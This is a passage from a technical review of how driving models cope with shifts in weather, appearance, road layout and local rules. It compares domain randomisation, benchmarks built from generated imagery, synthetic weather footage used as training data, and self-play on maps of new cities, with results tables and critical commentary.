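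The correlation here is across the drives of a single system, so Xiaomi's −0.88 across versions and the 0.87 for snow can't be used in its place. The method also requires road drives and simulated scenarios from the same mix of conditions. It can make a modest road test in the rain more informative, but it can't replace that test with dry drives and simulated rain.

The operator would check a simulated drop by applying the method separately in each condition and comparing the two corrected estimates with the simulator's own. Simulated rain that omits spray would tend to understate the drop and also lower the correlation. If ρ fell from 0.8 in dry weather to 0.3 in rain, matching the precision of 100 rainy road drives would take 92 road drives instead of 37, so the method would barely reduce road testing in the condition the operator most needs to test.

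## Making models less dependent on their training conditions

Designers can add rain to a simulated street for training as well as for testing. Domain randomisation, the oldest method of this kind, varies many properties of a scene at random so that the model can't rely on any one setting. Newer methods use generated video, an image network that stays fixed during training, or practice on the map of the new city.

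### Random variation as a training method

An engineer who uses domain randomisation first chooses the factors to vary, such as lighting, textures and camera position, and sets a range for each. For every training scene the simulator draws a value from each range, and the model trains on the results with labels that the simulator supplies. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) expresses this as a loss. With the symbols used earlier for fitting a driving model, the model minimises

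average over x and e of L(y, π(o(x, e)))

Here x is what matters for the answer, such as a car's position, and e is what the engineer assumes doesn't matter, such as the car's paint. The simulator renders the image o(x, e), and y is the right answer. If y does not depend on e, minimising this loss pushes the model towards answers that ignore e. If y does depend on e, as the right braking depends on the road's grip, a model that ignores e will be wrong, and the engineer has to include e in its input.

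Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) describe the method in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They wanted a robot arm to find a small object on a table from one webcam image, after training only on crude simulated pictures. They varied the camera, the lights, the number of other objects on the table and the random noise in the image, and gave every surface a random colour, gradient or checker pattern, with no attempt at realism. They hypothesised that, with enough variation in training, the network would process real images as one more variation.

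On 480 real images the error averaged about 1.5 cm, and the robot picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. The error in simulation was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so the simulated range did not cover reality completely. The researchers then left out one kind of variation at a time, and the table gives the average error on real images in centimetres.

| Training | Object alone | Other objects present | Object partly hidden |
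|---|---|---|---|
| Everything varied | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No random noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No other objects | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Leaving noise out of the training images hardly mattered, but leaving out the other objects quadrupled the error when other objects stood on the real table. The variety of textures mattered more than the number of images. With 1,000 random textures, 1,000 images worked about as well as 10,000, but with fewer textures the error rose sharply.

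The method makes the detector for the partly hidden car steadier across cities but less accurate at home. If an engineer trains it on simulated cars whose lengths average 4.5 m with a standard deviation of 1.0 m, the weight on the length reading rises from 0.2 to 0.74, and the typical error is 0.47 m both where cars average 4 m and where they average 5 m. Training on cars from both cities had a similar effect, with a typical error of 0.42 m.

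If the simulated lengths have a standard deviation of 3 m, the typical error in either city is 0.58 m, barely better than the raw reading's 0.6 m, because the training lengths vary too much to help the detector correct a noisy reading. If the range is too narrow for the place, the detector again underestimates length. The first randomised detector would have an error of 0.80 m where vehicles average 7 m. Varying the paint but not the length leaves the error abroad at 0.84 m.

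Simulating a wider range of conditions also leaves a smaller share of training scenes that resemble real ones. If real conditions fill a tenth of the range for each of five independent factors, only one simulated scene in 100,000 resembles them in all five.

Later variants choose the ranges more carefully. Structured domain randomisation, from 2018, places objects at random but only where they make sense, such as cars on roads. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020) describes two others. One adjusts the ranges until the policy behaves similarly in simulation and on the real robot, which requires some real data. The other, automatic domain randomisation, gradually makes the simulated environments harder.

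### The same streets in ten styles

The navdream benchmark tests how well such variation protects a driving model against changes in appearance. Wang, Zhou and colleagues used the image generator Flux to repaint the three front camera views of 2,304 real scenes from NAVSIM's navtest set in ten styles: heavy rain, heavy snow, dawn, dusk, light dust, dappled light, motion blur, digital noise, a vintage photograph and the toy-like look of CARLA. The street, the traffic and the driver's recorded path stay the same in every style.

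The experiments covered three planners. LTF predicts a single path, a camera-only version of DiffusionDrive refines rough candidate paths step by step, and GTRS-Dense scores a large set of ready-made paths. Each planner was tested in its ordinary version, in a version also trained on five of the styles, and in a version with a frozen image encoder, which stays fixed while the rest of the planner trains. The frozen encoder was DINOv3, which had learned from a vast number of unlabelled web images.

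The scores below are EPDMS values out of 100, measured on the other five styles in scenes set aside for evaluation. Each drop is relative to the same version's score on the original images.

| Planner | Ordinary version, original images | Ordinary version, unseen styles | Drop | Drop after training on five other styles | Drop with frozen DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.5 | 76.0 | 10.1% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
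| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 | 80.4 | 7.9% | 5.3% | 0.7% |
| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 | 82.9 | 5.8% | 3.1% | 0.7% |

The ordinary planners failed in different ways. LTF stayed inside the drivable area in 87.5% of scenes, down from 92.4%. GTRS-Dense mostly stayed on the road, but its progress score fell from 81.8 to 75.9.

Training on five styles removed between a third and three fifths of the drop. Wang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that randomisation mostly adapts a model to the particular styles it trains on. But Tobin and colleagues needed about 1,000 textures for a tabletop, so a result from five styles is weak evidence of what broader randomisation could do.

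The frozen encoder removed about 90% of the drop, which also helps to validate the benchmark. If the generator had moved lane markings or erased cars, the planners with frozen encoders should have done worse too, so the repainted images must have kept nearly everything a planner needs.

The frozen DINOv3 encoder also differs from the ordinary encoders in its size and earlier training. To isolate the effect of freezing, the researchers trained two copies of LTF from the same, smaller DINOv3 network, keeping it frozen in one and fine-tuning it in the other. Both scored 86.4 on the original navdream images. In the unseen styles, the fine-tuned copy fell to 79.9 (a 7.5% drop) and the frozen copy to 84.5 (a 2.2% drop). The pretrained starting point alone therefore removed only about a quarter of ordinary LTF's 10.1% drop.

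A likely reason is that fine-tuning reshapes the features around whatever predicts the driver's path in the recordings, including the usual colours of road and sky. This does no harm on familiar images. The fine-tuned copy scored slightly higher on the full navtest set (86.8 against 86.4), and its weakness appears only when the look of the images changes.

Freezing protects only the encoder. The layers above it still learn from the driving recordings and can pick up shortcuts there. DINOv3 had very probably been trained on web images that included snow, dusk and old photographs, so these styles were new to the planner but not to its encoder. A sensor image unlike anything on the web could still make the encoder fail. The benefit of freezing also doesn't carry over reliably to new places. In the experiments between Boston and Singapore described earlier, freezing a photograph-trained encoder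 helped in one direction and hurt in the other.

On navhard, the harder two-stage test, the ordinary LTF scored 25.2, compared with 30.2 after training on the five styles and 30.4 with the frozen encoder. Both changes helped, but most of the difficulty there evidently has little to do with colour and light.

The fixed path also means that navdream scores planners in the snowy scene as if the road were dry. A planner that sensibly slowed down for the generated snow would lose points for progress, which may account for some of GTRS-Dense's loss. The benchmark therefore tests whether a planner can cope with the look of snow, but it doesn't test whether the planner can drive on it.

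*muSync-GS* (2026) begins to fill this gap by generating driving video in which a change in the weather or the road also changes how the tyres respond, how the car brakes and how the camera moves, for example when the car's nose dips under braking. The paper leaves using the method to train or test driving policies for future work.

### Generated bad weather as training data

The same kind of generator can add rare weather to a training set. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) starts from a recorded clip with a labelled map and labelled road users. It draws the lanes, signs and boxes as a simple animation, and a language model rewrites the clip's description for rain, snow, fog or another time of day. A video generator then produces a new clip that follows the animation and the new description. The layout stays the same, so the original labels still fit. Another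 model checks the clips for visible faults, and it discarded 3% of them.

They trained a lane detector on 2,000 real clips, then added equal numbers of altered clips made either with simple image filters or with the generator. The table gives the detector's F1 score on real test clips.

| Training data | All conditions | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real clips only | 0.532 | 0.458 | 0.524 | 0.547 |
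| With image filters | 0.546 | 0.483 | 0.551 | 0.558 |
| With generated clips | 0.566 | 0.506 | 0.572 | 0.581 |

Generated clips raised the score in rain by 10.4%, and the best mixture raised it in fog by 9.4%. Simple filters achieved about half the gain in rain and fog and a third of it at night, using a tiny fraction of the computation.

Generated clips help less as the amount of real data grows. With 20,000 real clips, the gain in fog was 2.4%. In object detection, generated clips raised the score in fog from 0.167 to 0.195, while ten times as many real clips raised it to 0.272. A detector that used all six cameras improved slightly with half as many generated clips as real ones, but with equal numbers of each it got slightly worse in fog (0.208, against 0.212 without generated clips).

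Ren and colleagues describe the shrinking gain as saturation and expect more varied clips to help. Alternatively, the generator may mainly pass on what it learned from its own training data, which included about 20,000 hours of NVIDIA's recordings. In that case, a company would gain a lot from the generator if it had few foggy clips of its own, but little if it already had many.

Results at night are less encouraging. *AutoWeather4D* (2026) reports that adding footage from NVIDIA's Cosmos generator to a pixel-labelling network's training data raised its score on Dark Zurich from 23.92 to 23.93. It attributes the small gains in its tests to an already highly optimised baseline. But the baseline seems to have had plenty of room to improve, because the network described earlier, trained on real night and bad-weather images, scored 50.56 on the same collection. The comparison is rough, since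 the two networks differ in design.

A weather generator also has to balance realism against keeping the labels valid. *AutoAWG* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general difficulty of existing generators. Realistic dense fog may hide a distant pedestrian whose box remains in the labels, and the detector then learns to report people it can't see. Thin fog keeps the labels valid, but the detector learns less from it. The AutoAWG generator applies strong weather to most of the image and preserves the objects that matter for safety.

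Generated footage can help planners as well as detectors. *FrozenDrive* (2026) converted ordinary scenes to night or rain and trained the planner SparseDrive on the mixture, which lowered its planning errors in those conditions. *Drive&Gen* (2025) paired real videos with generated versions that had the same recorded paths. Fine-tuning a planner on both gave a smaller displacement error in real rain than fine-tuning on real videos alone.

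Generated snow, like the artificial snow discussed earlier, leaves the recorded path unchanged, so a planner can't learn from it to brake earlier. The other traffic doesn't adapt either. One of Ren and colleagues' rewritten descriptions has cars "driving cautiously" through snow, but in the animation they move just as they did on the original night, when there was no snow.

### Practice on real maps

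None of these methods changes the road layout or the side of the road people drive on. To vary those, researchers train a policy in a simulator that contains only maps and moving boxes representing road users, which runs fast because it doesn't render images.

Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), at the software company Applied Intuition, built such a simulator, *TerraZero*. Its policies learn by self-play, in which one policy drives many cars that interact with each other. They start from random behaviour and use no human driving data. The simulator uses real maps and randomises almost everything else, including the number and size of the vehicles, the traffic lights, crashed cars, roadworks and jaywalkers. It also multiplies each car's throttle response, steering response, maximum acceleration and maximum speed by random factors between 0.5 and 1.5.

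This variety helps when it includes situations like those the model will face. On InterPlan, the benchmark of rare interactions, one policy scored 70.9 on the official 80 scenarios, compared with 63.7 for the best earlier planner. Wu and colleagues note that InterPlan's construction zones, accidents and jaywalkers resemble scenes in the policy's training.

They also trained separate policies on different sets of maps and tested each one elsewhere. Their realism score runs from 0 to 1 and compares the simulated cars' speeds, gaps and road positions with those of recorded drivers. A policy trained only on American cities, where traffic keeps right, scored 0.747 in Singapore, where it keeps left, compared with 0.748 for a policy whose training included Singapore. On a safety score that also checks driving direction, five policies averaged 0.833 in Singapore, among the highest values for any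 test location.

Wu and colleagues say this left-hand driving emerged "without explicit supervision", but the policy had strong hints. Its input included nearby lane segments with their directions, and its training penalised any car that pointed away from its lane's direction. In the test, cars also started from recorded positions, already on the correct side. With about 100 scenes for each combination, the result shows that any loss was small, but the gap of 0.001 is too small to interpret.

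A second study, *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), found the opposite. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues trained a policy by imitation on 3,200 recorded scenes from Singapore and tested it in Boston. It reached its goal in 36.7% of scenes, against 55.8% for a policy trained in Boston. In one example, it kept left, and two of the cars it controlled collided head-on.

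Several differences between the studies could explain the contrast, and the experiments rule some of them out as the whole story.

Driving on the wrong side of the road explains little of the loss in the second study. When the researchers mirrored Boston's map so that its traffic kept left, the Singapore policy's success rate rose to 38.2%, closing only 1.5 points of a 19-point gap. Mirroring Singapore's map for the Boston policy closed 1.7 points of a 13-point gap. Both gains are small enough to be chance. Head-on crashes are not a typical failure. These results also make the side of the road a less likely explanation for the large errors between Boston and Singapore reported earlier.

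Self-play alone doesn't solve the problem either. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues took a policy trained by imitation in Boston and trained it further by self-play there. This improved its driving in Singapore, but it still did much worse than a policy that had practised on Singapore's map.

The difference in rewards may matter more. The Boston self-play rewarded reaching the goal and penalised collisions and leaving the road, with no term for lane direction. It also penalised the policy for straying from the imitation policy, which had learned to keep right from Boston's drivers. The policy in *TerraZero* had no human habits to preserve, and its lane-direction penalty applied at every step. In a right-hand city, "keep right" and "follow the lane's direction" usually agree, like the length and height cues in the underspecified car detector. They can conflict on one-way streets, and a lane-direction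 penalty gives the policy an incentive to learn the second rule.

Varied training and general driving skill may also explain why some policies transfer better than others. *TerraZero* randomised its cars and traffic heavily, and a policy trained on only five artificial CARLA towns transferred almost as well as one trained on hundreds of thousands of real scenes. Wu and colleagues therefore credit the randomisation rather than the amount of map data. The imitation policies were weak everywhere, failing in more than 40% of scenes even in the cities they were trained on.

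The measures also differ, and realism scores can miss failures. In Singapore, the Boston imitation policy scored 0.680 for realism, close to the local policy's 0.701, but it reached its goal in 42% of scenes, compared with 55% for the local policy. Similar realism scores are therefore weaker evidence than *TerraZero*'s safety score.

My guess would be that the lane-direction reward did most of the work, but no experiment has isolated it.

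 Training *TerraZero* without that reward, or adding it to the Boston self-play, would test the idea.

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues' own remedy, NOMAD, moves the practice to the new city. It needs the city's lane map, speed limits and a rough figure for traffic density, but no recordings of how people drive there. A simple program places cars on the map and gives them goals, and the imitation policy from the old city then improves by self-play. Training maximises

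reward − 0.08 · D(π⁰, π)

where D measures how far the new policy π has moved from the imitation policy π⁰. The penalty keeps the driving human-like unless the new map demands a change.

NOMAD raised the success rate of a policy moved from Boston to Singapore from 42% to between 87% and 94%, depending on the chosen balance between success and realism. The share of scenes in which the car failed by leaving the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9%. A policy trained by self-play in Singapore without the imitation policy succeeded 99% of the time but drove less like a person. Adding 3,200 recorded Singapore scenes to the training improved on NOMAD only modestly, so the map supplied most of what the original policy lacked.

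These results come from nine-second simulations in which the policy usually controls every moving car. When the other cars replayed recorded movements instead, the policy succeeded less often, though still far more often than the imitation policy. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues also list things a map leaves out, such as kerbside parking and local driving customs.

### Matching the remedy to the shift

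| Shift | Remedy | Evidence and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar look | Frozen pretrained encoder | Removed about 90% of the loss on navdream, but with the correct path held fixed |
| Weather that is rare in the recordings | Generated footage | Clear gains with few real clips, small ones with many |
| Road layout and side of the road | Self-play on the new map, or on varied maps with lane directions | Large gains in simulation, without cameras |
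| Vehicle sizes | Local averages, or random sizes | Random sizes cost accuracy at home |
| Grip | Random vehicle dynamics, with the current values in the input | No road test in these studies |
| Traffic rules | The rule or the location in the input | No test in these studies |
| Local manners | Local recordings | Wayve's adaptation to the United States, on an unnamed measure |

Grip and traffic rules, unlike paint and light, change the correct action, so a policy needs their values as input when they are randomised. *TerraZero* already does this for vehicle dynamics by giving the policy each car's random factors, so it can learn to drive a sluggish car differently from a lively one. The range would have to be wider to cover snow, because packed snow offers about 0.29 times the grip of a dry road (0.2 against 0.7), well below the range's lower limit of 0.5. A real car would also have to estimate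 its grip, which the simulator supplies.

Traffic rules could be handled the same way. *TerraZero* penalises any car that crosses the stop line on red, so its policies would probably wait at a red light even where a right turn is legal. An engineer could instead vary whether right turns on red are allowed from scene to scene, and include the rule in the input. The policy would then have practised under both rules before it reached a new country, and someone would only have to tell it which one applies.

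Engineers can also combine remedies, for example by using a frozen encoder to detect road users and a planner trained by self-play to drive among them. This creates another distribution shift, because the planner trained on perfect positions but now receives a detector's estimates. *TerraZero* can add random errors and remove objects during training, although this option is off by default. Random errors would prepare the planner for a detector whose estimates jitter, but not for one that underestimates the length of every car in a new country by 0.8 m.
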